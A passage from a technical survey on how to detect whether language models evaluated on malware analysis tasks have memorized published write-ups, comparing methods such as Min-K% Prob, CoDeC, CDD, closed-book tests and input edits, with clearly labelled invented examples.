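The gain also depends on how much has been published about the malware. Coverage of WannaCry's kill switch is probably closer to the 144-copy condition than to the 4-copy one. A single blog post about an obscure family is below both, and the gain from it could be too small to measure. That estimate is uncertain for commercial models, because the pretraining experiments stopped at 7 billion parameters and larger models can gain more from the same number of copies.

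*LeakScale* also compares memory with pure guessing. A capable model can often work out a password stealer's behavior from its code, so memory would add less to its score than to that of a model that only guesses.

Malware families raise a further problem because their samples resemble one another. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) tested what happens when training data contains reworded equivalents of test items. In one experiment on a reasoning benchmark, these made up 5% of the fine-tuning examples. Partway through training, the contaminated version of Qwen3.5-9B-base was 15.0 points ahead of a clean version on the items whose equivalents it had seen, and 12.6 points ahead on other items from the same benchmark. Exact copies helped with those other items about as much as the reworded versions did.

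If the same is true of malware tests, write-ups of some Graywick builds could raise a model's score on builds that nobody has described. Comparing described and undescribed samples from the same family would then miss most of the effect. In the reasoning experiment, the equivalent comparison would have shown a difference of about 2 points, although contamination had added 15 points.

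## Testing a model for memory of particular items

In the leakage experiments, researchers knew what each model had trained on because they supplied the data. People who test an existing model usually don't know, so they look for signs of memory in its behavior. The methods they can use depend on their access. Some require the training data, and others require the probability the model assigns to each token. With most commercial models, testers see only the text the model writes.

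### Searching open training data

When the training data is open, a tester can search it for short runs of tokens (n-grams) from a test item. *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) added test items to the training data of small models, and a search for shared 3-grams separated the added items perfectly from clean ones. But showing that a model memorized an item requires testing the model itself.

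Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, combined the two kinds of evidence in an early study of code. They examined collections of real software bugs and their fixes, including Defects4J, a set of Java bugs first released in 2014. The Stack contained 80% of the repositories the Defects4J bugs came from. They then gave models part of each fixed file and checked whether the next five tokens the models generated matched the original. codegen-multi, an older code model, reached 82% accuracy on Defects4J.

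This doesn't mean that it had memorized 82% of the code. On Java and Python repositories from 2024, which the models had probably never seen, average accuracy was still 47% and 48%, because much code follows common patterns. Exact matching can also count a correct answer as wrong. Llama 3.1 70B failed on one sequence only because it added a line break.

### Negative log-likelihood and Min-K% Prob

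Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. The simplest way to measure this is the average negative log-likelihood. For a text x of N tokens,

NLL(x) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. A low value means that the model found the text predictable. Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power of this value.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced Min-K% Prob, which uses only the least predictable tokens. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few surprising words, and these should be less surprising to a model that has trained on it. The method selects the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, E tokens in all, and averages their log-probabilities:

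Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the selected tokens only. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data. Shi and colleagues set k to 20.

In this example, the write-up of Graywick, the invented password stealer, contains the sentence "The copies greet each other with copper lantern nine." The table gives invented probabilities from two models, one of which trained on the write-up. Each word counts as one token, as does the period.

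| Token | Model without the write-up | Model with the write-up |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| copies | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| greet | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| each | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| other | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| with | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| copper | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| lantern | 0.002 | 0.30 |
| nine | 0.001 | 0.40 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| **Average NLL** | 3.32 | 1.47 |
| **Min-20% Prob** | −8.06 | −3.45 |

With ten tokens and k = 20, Min-K% Prob averages the two lowest log-probabilities. For the model without the write-up, these belong to "copper" and "nine", so the score is (−9.21 − 6.91)/2 = −8.06. For the other model, they belong to "copper" and "greet", so the score is (−3.91 − 3.00)/2 = −3.45. The gap is wider than for average NLL because words like "other" no longer reduce it.

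A tester might set the threshold at −5, but a routine sentence about malware could pass it even if the model has not memorized it. If the two least likely tokens in such a sentence have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.15, its score is −2.10, which is closer to zero than the memorized sentence's score. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% Prob tends to flag unseen text made up of common words.

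Researchers usually report the accuracy of these methods as an AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen seen text above a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Shi and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 with articles about events from 2023 onward. Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72, and perplexity had 0.67. Detection was easier with larger models and longer texts. But old and new articles differ in names and topics, so some of this accuracy may come from recognizing the period rather than the text.

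### Poisoned Chalice

*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues) describes a 2026 competition on source code that tried to remove such clues. Katzy and colleagues took seen files from a subset of The Stack v2 and unseen files from a dataset that excludes near-duplicates of it. They trained a simple classifier to separate them by their words alone, and kept only the files it got wrong. Competitors developed their methods on StarCoder2 models. The final evaluation used new files and also Mellum, a model the competitors had not worked with.

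Simple probability scores were barely better than guessing. On StarCoder2-3B, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.597 and average NLL had 0.594. The winning method, SERSEM, reached 0.773 on the same model and 0.753 on Mellum. SERSEM gives less weight to predictable syntax and more to comments, long names, text strings and notes such as "TODO". It also uses the model's internal activations, so it requires access to the model's parameters, which ordinary commercial interfaces don't provide.

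SERSEM's results may be somewhat inflated. If a word classifier gets every remaining file wrong, reversing its answers would classify them all correctly. A method that learned from the filtered files could have picked up part of this reversed pattern.

A tester could apply SERSEM to leaked malware source code, but decompiled code keeps few of the features SERSEM uses, apart from strings. The competition covered Go, Java, Python, Ruby and Rust, but not C or C++, the languages of the four major leaks.

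### CoDeC

Contamination may be detectable across a whole dataset even if single items are hard to classify. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) proposes Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), which checks whether one example from a dataset helps a model predict another.

The tester first records the model's average log-probability for the tokens of an item x. Next, the tester puts a random item from the same dataset in front of x and measures x again. The change in confidence is

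Δ(x) = log-probability with the example − log-probability without it.

The example usually helps a model that is new to the dataset by showing its format and vocabulary, but it adds little for a model that trained on the dataset and may interfere with recall. The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative. If an extra write-up lowers a model's confidence on 85 of 100 malware write-ups, the score is 85%.

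Zawalski and colleagues tested 13 models with known training data. CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob and 75.7% for average loss (the same quantity as average NLL). About 100 items were enough for a stable CoDeC score. The researchers treat a score above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%.

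CoDeC's 99.9% applies to whole datasets and doesn't show whether it can identify a single memorized write-up. The seen datasets were parts of the models' training corpora, while the unseen ones included benchmarks, news and websites from after the training cutoff, so the two groups differed in more than whether the model had seen them.

Training on similar material can also raise a CoDeC score. After a model trained on part of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, CoDeC gave high scores to MMLU questions that the model hadn't seen. If a security company uses one template for all its write-ups, a high score could therefore mean that the model has learned the company's style rather than the contents of the reports used to make the test.

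### Tests on sets the size of a benchmark

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested CoDeC and two other methods on 25 models in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. On four parts of the Pile, CoDeC flagged both the training data and the held-out test data for every model size, so it was right half the time, the same as a method that always reports contamination.

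LLM Dataset Inference combines several probability scores to test whether a suspect dataset looks more familiar to a model than a reference set the model hasn't seen. It was correct in 28 of 32 cases on the Pile. But it wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of MMLU and DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, when Zarzecki and colleagues used the benchmarks' test questions as the reference set. They suggest that the two sets of questions differed in style or difficulty.

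Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has a small model write the reference set instead of requiring an existing one. With 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile, the method was correct in only 12 of 32 cases, because the artificial text was too easy to distinguish from the real text. When almost all the data was available to train the small model, the method was correct in 23 cases.

A malware tester would need write-ups that were not in the model's training data but resembled the suspect ones in every other way. Newer write-ups from the same company are the obvious choice, but they describe newer malware and may differ in vocabulary. If they do, a tester using LLM Dataset Inference could again mistake a difference in content for memory.

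A negative result may also mean that the test was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest contaminated share that a method can detect:

α_min ≈ 2.486 / (e√m).

Here m is the number of independent items, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. The constant corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting real contamination. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the AUC of 0.597 for Min-K% Prob in the competition corresponds to an e of about 0.35. With 100 malware samples, the method would reliably detect contamination only if it affected at least 71% of them. For the 609 malware questions in *CyberSOCEval*, the limit would be about 29%, or higher because several questions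 can concern the same sample.

These figures are only a rough guide. When Shihab and colleagues used the formula to choose sample sizes, it failed in all nine settings that had passed their other checks.

### Completing a text from its beginning

A completion test needs only the model's text output. The tester supplies the beginning of an item, lets the model continue, and compares the continuation with the real ending. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often the test gives wrong answers, using seven models and 500 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. One version of the test requires an exact match. Another flags continuations that score at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches in the same order.

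Short endings caused many of the flags. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received the first 60% of each problem, the ROUGE-L test flagged 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left but only 5.5% of those with at least 25. Anand also used 30 competition problems from 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Given 80% of the text, the models completed 6.2% of these problems exactly, often because only a standard request such as "Find m+n" was left. With 40% or 60% of the text, they completed none exactly.

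Comparing several models on the same item removes many of these false positives. Anand counted a completion as specific to one model only if models from other families did poorly on that item. This reduced the share of flagged problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3. However, the comparison would miss a famous write-up that every model had memorized.

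Further training can hide memory from a completion test. Anand cites an earlier result in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each. DeepSeek fine-tuned this model to produce R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which showed specific recall on at most 3.4% of problems. The fine-tuned model may still benefit from what the original memorized, although Anand's results don't establish this.

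Security researchers have used completion tests to argue that contamination is unlikely. *PromptArmor* (2025), which proposes a defense against malicious instructions hidden in text, gave GPT-4.1 the beginning of every item in a security benchmark. Only 3.5% of the completions exceeded its similarity threshold, and the paper concluded that the model had probably not memorized the data. Like the failed reconstruction of PrimeVul items, this result is evidence only against verbatim recall.

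### Repeated answers and CDD

Memory may also show up as a lack of variety. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, introduced CDD, short for Contamination Detection via output Distribution. The tester asks a question once with randomness turned off, so that the model always chooses the most likely token, and then 50 more times with some randomness. CDD counts how many of the 50 answers stay close to the original. If s₀ is the original answer and s₁ to sₙ are the others,

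Peak = (1/n) × the number of answers sᵢ with ED(sᵢ, s₀) ≤ αl.

ED is the edit distance in tokens, l is the length of the longest answer (up to 100 tokens), and α is 0.05. A 100-token answer therefore counts as close if it differs by at most five edits. If 12 of the 50 answers are close, the peak is 0.24. Dong and colleagues flag anything above 0.01, so one close answer of the 50 is enough.

In their tests, CDD was correct 71.5% of the time on programming problems and 70.6% on reasoning problems, compared with 56.3% and 52.7% for Min-K% Prob. Sela found the opposite ranking in March 2026, in tests on models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The table shows Sela's results for the 410-million-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 0.50 equal to chance.

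| Training method | Copies of each leaked item | CDD | Perplexity | Min-K% Prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapter | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Small adapter | 10 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Large adapter | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Large adapter | 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All parameters | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All parameters | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CDD worked only when training had made the model produce nearly the same answer every time. With the small adapter, the model learned from the leaked problems but still varied its answers, so CDD did no better than chance. Sela's models are far smaller than commercial ones, but the same explanation could apply to commercial models.

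CDD would miss a model's memory of Graywick's behaviors if the model described them in different words each time. When a malware test asks for a yes-or-no verdict, CDD would wrongly flag memorization in a model that consistently answers "malicious" after analyzing the code.

### Boilerplate, library code and paraphrase

Malware often includes ordinary library code for compression, encryption or network traffic. Any code model will predict a popular compression routine well, even in a sample that was not in its training data. A completion test can then produce an exact match, and a probability test can flag the file. Removing known library functions before the test would reduce these false positives.

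Library code can also hide memorization. Suppose a leaked source file has 2,000 tokens, of which only 100 are distinctive. If memorization reduces the negative log-likelihood of each of those 100 tokens from 6 to 1, the average for the file falls by only 0.25, which could easily be less than the normal variation between files.

Boilerplate in write-ups has similar effects. Many reports say that a program "contacts its command-and-control server", so a model can finish the phrase without remembering the report. Anand found that stock phrases common to many problems explained only 21% of the ROUGE-L flags. More often, a model could predict the end of a problem from its beginning. Likewise, once a report has described the theft of browser passwords, its next sentence may be easy to guess.

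Paraphrased write-ups mainly cause false negatives, and the evidence on how much they matter is mixed. In Shi and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing reduced the AUC of Min-K% Prob by at most 0.02. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports a larger drop, from 0.623 to 0.581, for passages of 32 tokens. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on reading-comprehension questions and found exact copies easier to detect than paraphrases.

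Testing the model on the wrong document, such as Ghidra's output instead of the write-up, has the same effect. The tester has to either guess which public document supplied the answer or ask the model for the answer itself.

### SWE-Bench without the code

In a closed-book test, the model has to answer without seeing the code. The best-known example uses *SWE-Bench Verified*, a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 Python projects. Normally, a model receives the bug report and the project's code, and has to fix the bug. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the report and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing.

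OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the reports. It could have memorized the fix or inferred the file from the report. Liang and colleagues therefore tested other sets of tasks, and separately scored the reports that contained no file path or import statement. The table shows the results for o3.

| Tasks | All reports | Reports without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench Verified* | 76% | 70% |
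| Other tasks from the full *SWE-Bench* | 69% | 63% |
| Recent reports from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Reports from other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

The 55% shows how well a model can score without memorizing this benchmark, although it may also have learned the layout of the other popular projects. (The paper's abstract gives 53% as the highest score on these projects, but its chart shows 56%, for Claude 4 Opus.) The 21-point gap between the two scores is more informative than the 76% alone, but memory may not explain all of it. Experts had checked the reports in *SWE-Bench Verified*, so those reports may describe the problem more clearly than the others.

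Liang and colleagues also removed the functions that needed fixing and asked eight models to write them from the report, the function names and the rest of the file. For Claude 4 Opus, 34.9% of the five-token sequences it wrote for *SWE-Bench Verified* matched the real fix, compared with 18.2% for recent reports from the same projects. Matching the code is stronger evidence of memory than naming the right file, because exact code is harder to guess.

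Later studies reach different conclusions. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compared the file-finding task with matched controls. Models again did better on the benchmark, but the main confidence intervals for the difference all included zero. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed newer models each bug report a little at a time and had experts check the models' output for details not yet revealed. They found clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks for every model, and recall of the actual fix or its tests in more than 18%. The 65% figure includes file and function names, which a model can sometimes infer, so the 18% figure is better evidence of memory.

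### A closed-book test for malware

A malware version of this test would ask the evaluation's own questions but replace the sample with a small clue. Searches of research preprints found no such test, although a company may have published one elsewhere. The closest examples don't compare answers with and without the sample. Suryanto and colleagues wrote closed-book security questions, but these test general knowledge and have no matching malware sample. Deason and colleagues shortened their sandbox reports but didn't remove them. *Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"* (2025), which tests models on Android malware, acknowledges contamination but argues that it doesn't explain the models' failures.

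The choice of clue determines what the test measures:

| Clue | What a correct answer suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the question | The answer is easy to guess | Doesn't identify a sample |
| Hash | Memory of that sample | A model can know the sample but not its hash |
| Family name | Knowledge of the family | In the full test, the model may not recognize the family |
| A few strings | Recognition from evidence in the file | Some strings describe the behavior |

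A correct description of a program from its hash alone is the strongest evidence of memorization, because the hash reveals nothing about what the program does. A wrong answer is only weak evidence against memorization, since many models never learn to connect long hashes with descriptions. Prompting with strings from the program is closest to the real test, but the tester has to choose strings that identify the program without describing it, such as "copper lantern nine" for Graywick. The name of a browser's password file would reveal what the program steals.

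The model must have no web access during the test, and the questions must not contain clues. For example, "What does the scheduled task do?" reveals that the malware creates one. Suryanto and colleagues kept clues out of their own questions. To measure how often the model guesses correctly, the tester can ask the same kinds of questions using strings from samples that nobody has described.

The results can help separate memory from analysis in the earlier formula, S = m·q + (1 − m)·a. Let C be the closed-book score and g the accuracy of guessing. If the strings trigger the same memories as the full file,

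C = m·q + (1 − m)·g, so m = (C − g)/(q − g).

Suppose a model scores 68% with the full input, 39% with only strings, and 25% with only strings from undescribed samples. If its accuracy on samples it remembers is q = 0.95, then the share it remembers is m = 0.14/0.70 = 0.20. Its accuracy on the rest with the full input is a = (0.68 − 0.19)/0.80, or about 0.61. Memory therefore adds m·(q − a), or about 7 points, to the full-input score. This is less than the 14-point difference between the two strings-only scores because the model could have analyzed many of the remembered samples correctly anyway. The tester has to assume a value for q, and if it were 0.80, memory would add only 4 points.

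A test that uses only the strings can underestimate m, because the full program contains more clues that could trigger the model's memory. A family name can cause an overestimate by letting the model identify a sample that it would not have recognized from the code.

Deason and colleagues break down their results by malware family and topic, but scores for individual questions would add useful detail. If a model did best on the same families with and without the reports, memory would be a plausible reason, though those families might also have easier questions. Questions that the model answered correctly only with the full input would be better evidence of analysis, unless the extra clues had helped it recognize the malware. A tester could check for this by editing those clues.

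## Altering the input to separate memory from analysis

A tester can remove the code entirely, as in a closed-book test, or edit it. Removing or changing information in the input that a model's answer depends on should change the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model drew it from the rest of the input or from its training.

Some edits leave the correct answer unchanged. Renaming a variable doesn't affect what a program does, so a model that analyzes the code should still describe it correctly. Other edits change the correct answer. If a tester changes how many minutes a piece of malware waits, a model that analyzes the code should report the new number.

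### Renamed and scrambled decompiled code

Asjad applied this idea to refining decompiled code. The study compares 25 textbook functions, such as one that counts vowels, with 20 functions that Asjad wrote after finalizing the analysis plan. Asjad kept the new functions unpublished until the study appeared, so the tested models could not have memorized them. The two sets did not differ significantly on the seven measures of difficulty, which included loop depth and number of parameters.

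Asjad compiled the functions, stripped out the names, decompiled the result with Ghidra and had Claude Sonnet 5 refine three versions of each function:

- The intact version is Ghidra's own output.
- The renamed version swaps Ghidra's labels consistently. If `local_c` becomes `param_1`, it does so everywhere. The code still computes the same thing, but the labels no longer hint at type and storage, as `iVar1` does for a signed integer.
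- The scrambled version gives every occurrence of a label a random replacement from the same function. A loop counter can have one name where the loop starts, another where the code tests it and a third where it increases, so a reader can't follow a value from one line to the next.

To check what each edit destroyed, Asjad took all pairs of occurrences that referred to the same value in the intact code and counted how many still shared a name after the edit. For example, a counter that occurs four times forms six pairs, and renaming preserves all six. If the function has five labels, scrambling gives two occurrences the same name with a probability of one in five, so on average about one of the six pairs still matches. In the largest batch Asjad checked, 100% of pairs still matched after renaming and about 19% after scrambling, close to the 15–18% expected by chance.

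This check showed that the first "scrambled" inputs had actually been renamed. A full draft of the paper had already drawn conclusions about data flow from them.

### Chance baselines for names

Asjad scored each recovered name by its embedding similarity to the original. The scale is narrow, since two unrelated names from real code score about 0.31 and acceptable synonyms such as `count` and `counter` score only about 0.43.

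To set the chance baseline, Asjad compared the names that a model gave one function with the original names in other functions, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each model needs its own baseline because models choose different kinds of names than programmers do. An earlier baseline, built only from programmers' names, was up to 0.074 too high and made real recovery look like chance.

Asjad then repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.6 Flash on identical inputs. The table gives the results for intact code.

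| Functions | Source of names | Similarity | Chance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Ghidra | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.010 |
| Textbook | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.367 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Textbook | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.392 | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| New | Ghidra | 0.222 | 0.212 | 0.010 |
| New | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.309 | 0.237 | 0.072 |
| New | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.328 | 0.223 | 0.105 |

Both models clearly beat chance, even on functions they had never seen. Sonnet's score is about 64% of the way from chance to the synonym score on textbook functions, and about 36% of the way on new ones.

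The edits had no measurable effect on the names. For each model and each set of functions, Asjad compared the intact, renamed and scrambled code pairwise. In all 12 comparisons, the confidence interval for the difference included zero. On the new functions, Sonnet's average score differed by 0.001 between intact and scrambled code, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.034 to 0.030.

One new function had parameters originally named `values` and `count`. Sonnet kept Ghidra's labels, `param_1` and `param_2`, when given the intact code, but renamed them `arr` and `count` when given the scrambled code.

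### How to read the twelve null results

The models produced equally good names from scrambled code, both for textbook functions and for new ones. They had nothing to recall for the new functions, so something other than memory can produce this null result. The null result on textbook functions therefore isn't evidence of memory.

Prior knowledge is a likely explanation, probably combined with the parts of the code that scrambling leaves alone. Scrambling changes only labels, so the arithmetic, comparisons, constants and loops survive. If a value starts at zero and increases by one inside a loop, a model can name it `count` without tracing where else it goes. A model that gave every function the same stock names should score at about the chance level, so the models probably used something specific to each function. Asjad proposes testing this with a further version that changes the operations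 and keeps the labels, but did not run it.

Sonnet's names scored 0.144 higher than Ghidra's labels on textbook functions and 0.077 higher on new ones, a difference in the direction expected from memorization. Asjad's two preselected tests gave p-values of 0.079 and 0.081, so the result is inconclusive. The difference could also arise without memorization, because textbook functions may have more conventional names, and Asjad, who wrote the new functions knowing the hypothesis, may have unintentionally made their names harder to guess.

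The samples are small, and Asjad claims only to exclude contributions of 0.056 or more. Sonnet's margin on new functions was 0.072, so labels and data flow could account for a good part of it without the experiment detecting their effect. The full set of new functions gives a slightly tighter limit of 0.047, but Asjad kept 0.056 after repeating a 12-function analysis on identical inputs, which changed that analysis's detection limit from 0.039 to 0.056. The original plan required a p-value below 0.05 but used only five functions per set, and its statistical test can't produce a p-value below 0.0625 with so few.

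Several other instruments failed. The program that reassembled refined functions for testing broke when the model renamed functions or added comments, as instructed. This made refined code look about 20 percentage points less correct than Ghidra's. After the repair, 75 of 125 refined programs passed their tests, compared with 77 for Ghidra. A tool for checking whether two functions are equivalent gave informative results for only 9.2% of pairs, below the 20% that Asjad had required, which left three hypotheses untestable. The study confirmed none of its registered hypotheses. These failures do not affect the evidence on names, which comes from a different measurement, but the study provides little evidence about whether refined code is correct.

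### Memorization advantage in code models

*Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tests eight open code models on 19 datasets, editing the inputs by degrees. It assumes that a model that memorized an item should fail suddenly when the item changes a little, while a model that learned the general method should decline gradually.

For tasks that start from code, they replaced more and more variable names with random ones. For tasks that start from a written description, they used a language model to paraphrase it, moving further from the original wording each time. They collected three answers at each level of change. If P₀ is the average score on the original and P₁ to P₅ are the scores on increasingly altered versions, the sensitivity is the largest drop from one level to the next:

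sensitivity = max (Pₖ − Pₖ₊₁).

The table shows how this works with invented scores.

| Model | P₀ | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₄ | P₅ | Total drop | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Both models lose about half their score, but only model A has the sudden drop that the study associates with memory. The formula picks the largest of several drops, so random variation between answers also raises its result.

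Results differed widely by task:

| Task | Typical sensitivity | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing code | below 0.3 | |
| Writing code from a description | 0.2–0.4 | StarCoder on APPS, about 0.8 |
| Writing tests | 0.4–0.7 | |
| Repairing bugs | 0.5–0.8 | Defects4J, 0.2–0.4 |
| Detecting vulnerabilities | 0.4–0.8 | CVEFixes, below 0.1 |

StarCoder's score on APPS is the best evidence that the method can detect memory, because Djiré and colleagues list APPS among the model's training data. They also list CodeContests, another set of programming problems, but StarCoder showed no comparable jump on it, so a dataset can be in the training data without producing high sensitivity.

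The low scores on Defects4J and CVEFixes surprised the researchers, since both datasets are old and public. The researchers suggest that the models had learned general patterns, but acknowledge that a model trained on many copies of an item could still be relying on memory when it handles small changes to that item. This possibility matters for Defects4J because Ramos and colleagues had found 80% of its source repositories in The Stack. On the detection task, a model that calls every function vulnerable also has a sensitivity of zero, because its answer never changes, even though it has analyzed nothing.

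High sensitivity is also ambiguous. Djiré and colleagues note that it can reflect a gap in knowledge, where a model can handle the familiar form of a problem but not a variation. The typical sensitivity of 0.4–0.8 for vulnerability detection therefore doesn't measure how much of the models' scores came from memory.

Renaming identifiers also does little to stop a model from recognizing malware, because strings and constants are more likely to identify a decompiled sample than Ghidra's labels are.

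### When an edit makes the input harder

A model's score can drop after an edit because the edit removed a cue for recall or made the code harder to analyze. Data from Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, help separate these causes. They replaced the names in programs in several ways and asked models to predict the programs' output, a task in which names shouldn't matter. The table shows the percentage of correct first answers on 96 programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems.

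| Model | Original names | Placeholders such as `var1` | Look-alike strings | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 82.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 97.2 |

Losing a memory cue does not seem to explain the whole decline. All three edits remove the original names, so that loss alone should have lowered scores by about the same amount each time. But look-alike strings lowered every model's score the most, probably because variables with nearly identical names are hard to keep track of. This difficulty seems to account for at least half of GPT-4o's 14-point drop with look-alike strings, since placeholders lowered its score by only about 7 points.

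Removing constants also weakens analysis as well as recall, because analysts legitimately use them as evidence. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 432 puzzles built from compiled programs that use 48 encryption algorithms. In the hardest version, the program hides the algorithm's characteristic constants until it runs. A conventional tool that searches for known constants identified 20 of the 48 algorithms before this change and one after it. Language models also became much worse at naming the algorithm, and human experts found the same step difficult.

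When the models were unsure, they tended to name a familiar algorithm. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly answered AES, a very common encryption standard, 306 times. Chen and colleagues had written new implementations of all the algorithms to reduce contamination, so a familiar answer can be a default guess rather than a memory of the particular program.

Control edits help measure the added difficulty. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) inserted unused code without changing any names. When models judged whether a description matched a piece of code, the insertion cut GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 78% to 64%, but three other models each lost less than a percentage point. A tester who used only GPT-3.5-turbo, and whose edit to disrupt memory also lengthened the code, could easily mistake this effect for lost memory.

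Shen and colleagues also found a reason to prefer neutral names to misleading ones. They asked models to choose between the correct description of a function and the description of another function. GPT-4o-mini was right 99% of the time with either the original names or placeholders, but only 76% of the time with names borrowed from the other function. The borrowed names led the model toward the wrong answer instead of only removing a cue.

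As a further control, they chose 317 variables whose types were clear from nearby code and changed only the variables' names. Accuracy at identifying the types changed by at most about 3 points in either direction, and none of the changes were statistically significant. A malware test could include similar questions that can still be answered from the code after the edit. If the model starts getting those wrong, the edit has disturbed more than the intended cue.

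The table lists edits that a malware tester could use as controls.

| Control edit | What a drop in score would measure |
|---|---|
| Swap neutral labels for other neutral labels | Disturbance from editing when no useful cue is lost |
| Add unused code of the same length as the main edit | Difficulty from longer or stranger input |
| Change a detail that the question doesn't concern | General confusion |
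| Make the main edit to samples that nobody has described | Difficulty from the edit itself, with no write-up to remember |

The last control is the most useful because it helps estimate how much of a drop in score comes from lost memory. Suppose that hiding strings lowers a model's score from 70% to 55% on described samples and from 60% to 51% on undescribed ones. The score falls 15 points where memory could help and 9 where it couldn't, so about 6 points may come from lost memory. This assumes that the edit makes both groups harder to analyze by the same amount. Asjad's new functions serve as this control for the textbook functions, although scores didn't drop on either set.

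### Changing one published detail

A counterfactual-detail test avoids some of this ambiguity because the tester looks at which wrong answer the model gives. The tester picks a detail reported in a published write-up, changes it in the code, and asks the model about it. The answer indicates whether the model used the published value or the one in the code. None of the malware trials described earlier included such a test.

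The tester could change the pause in Graywick's decompiled text from 600,000 milliseconds (ten minutes) to 1,020,000 (17 minutes), then ask the model how often the malware sends passwords. The edit affects only the text, so the tester doesn't have to build a modified program.

A model that uses the code should answer 17 minutes. An answer of ten minutes suggests memory of the write-up, although ten is also a natural guess. Any other answer is a different kind of error, such as a wrong conversion of the new value, which Ghidra may print in hexadecimal as `0xf9060`.

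Suppose the tester does this for 100 described samples, changing one detail in each, and for 100 undescribed samples as a control. These results are invented:

| Answer | Described, original text | Described, altered text | Undescribed, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value shown in the text | 90 | 66 | 81 |
| Old value, no longer in the text | not applicable | 18 | 3 |
| Something else | 10 | 16 | 16 |

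The score on described samples falls by 24 points, from 90 to 66, but memory explains only part of the drop. The model gave the published value 18 times, and the control suggests that it would have guessed about three of those values without a write-up. Another six points of the drop come from more errors of other kinds, probably because some edits confused the model.

The same reasoning as in the closed-book test gives an estimate of m, the share of answers that come from memory. Let P be the rate of published values, b the rate of old values in the control group, and q the accuracy of memory. Then

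P = m·q + (1 − m)·b, so m = (P − b)/(q − b).

With P = 0.18, b = 0.03 and q = 0.95, m is 0.15/0.92, or about 16%.

This estimate is a minimum because it counts only the cases in which a model gave the memorized answer instead of the one in the code. A model might have memorized ten minutes but still report 17 because that number is in the text. On the original sample, where memory and the code agree, the same model could have relied on memory without anyone being able to tell.

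Experiments on ordinary text differ greatly in how often a model answers from memory when its input contradicts what it memorized. *Memory vs. Context?* credits Longpre and colleagues with formalizing this conflict in 2021.

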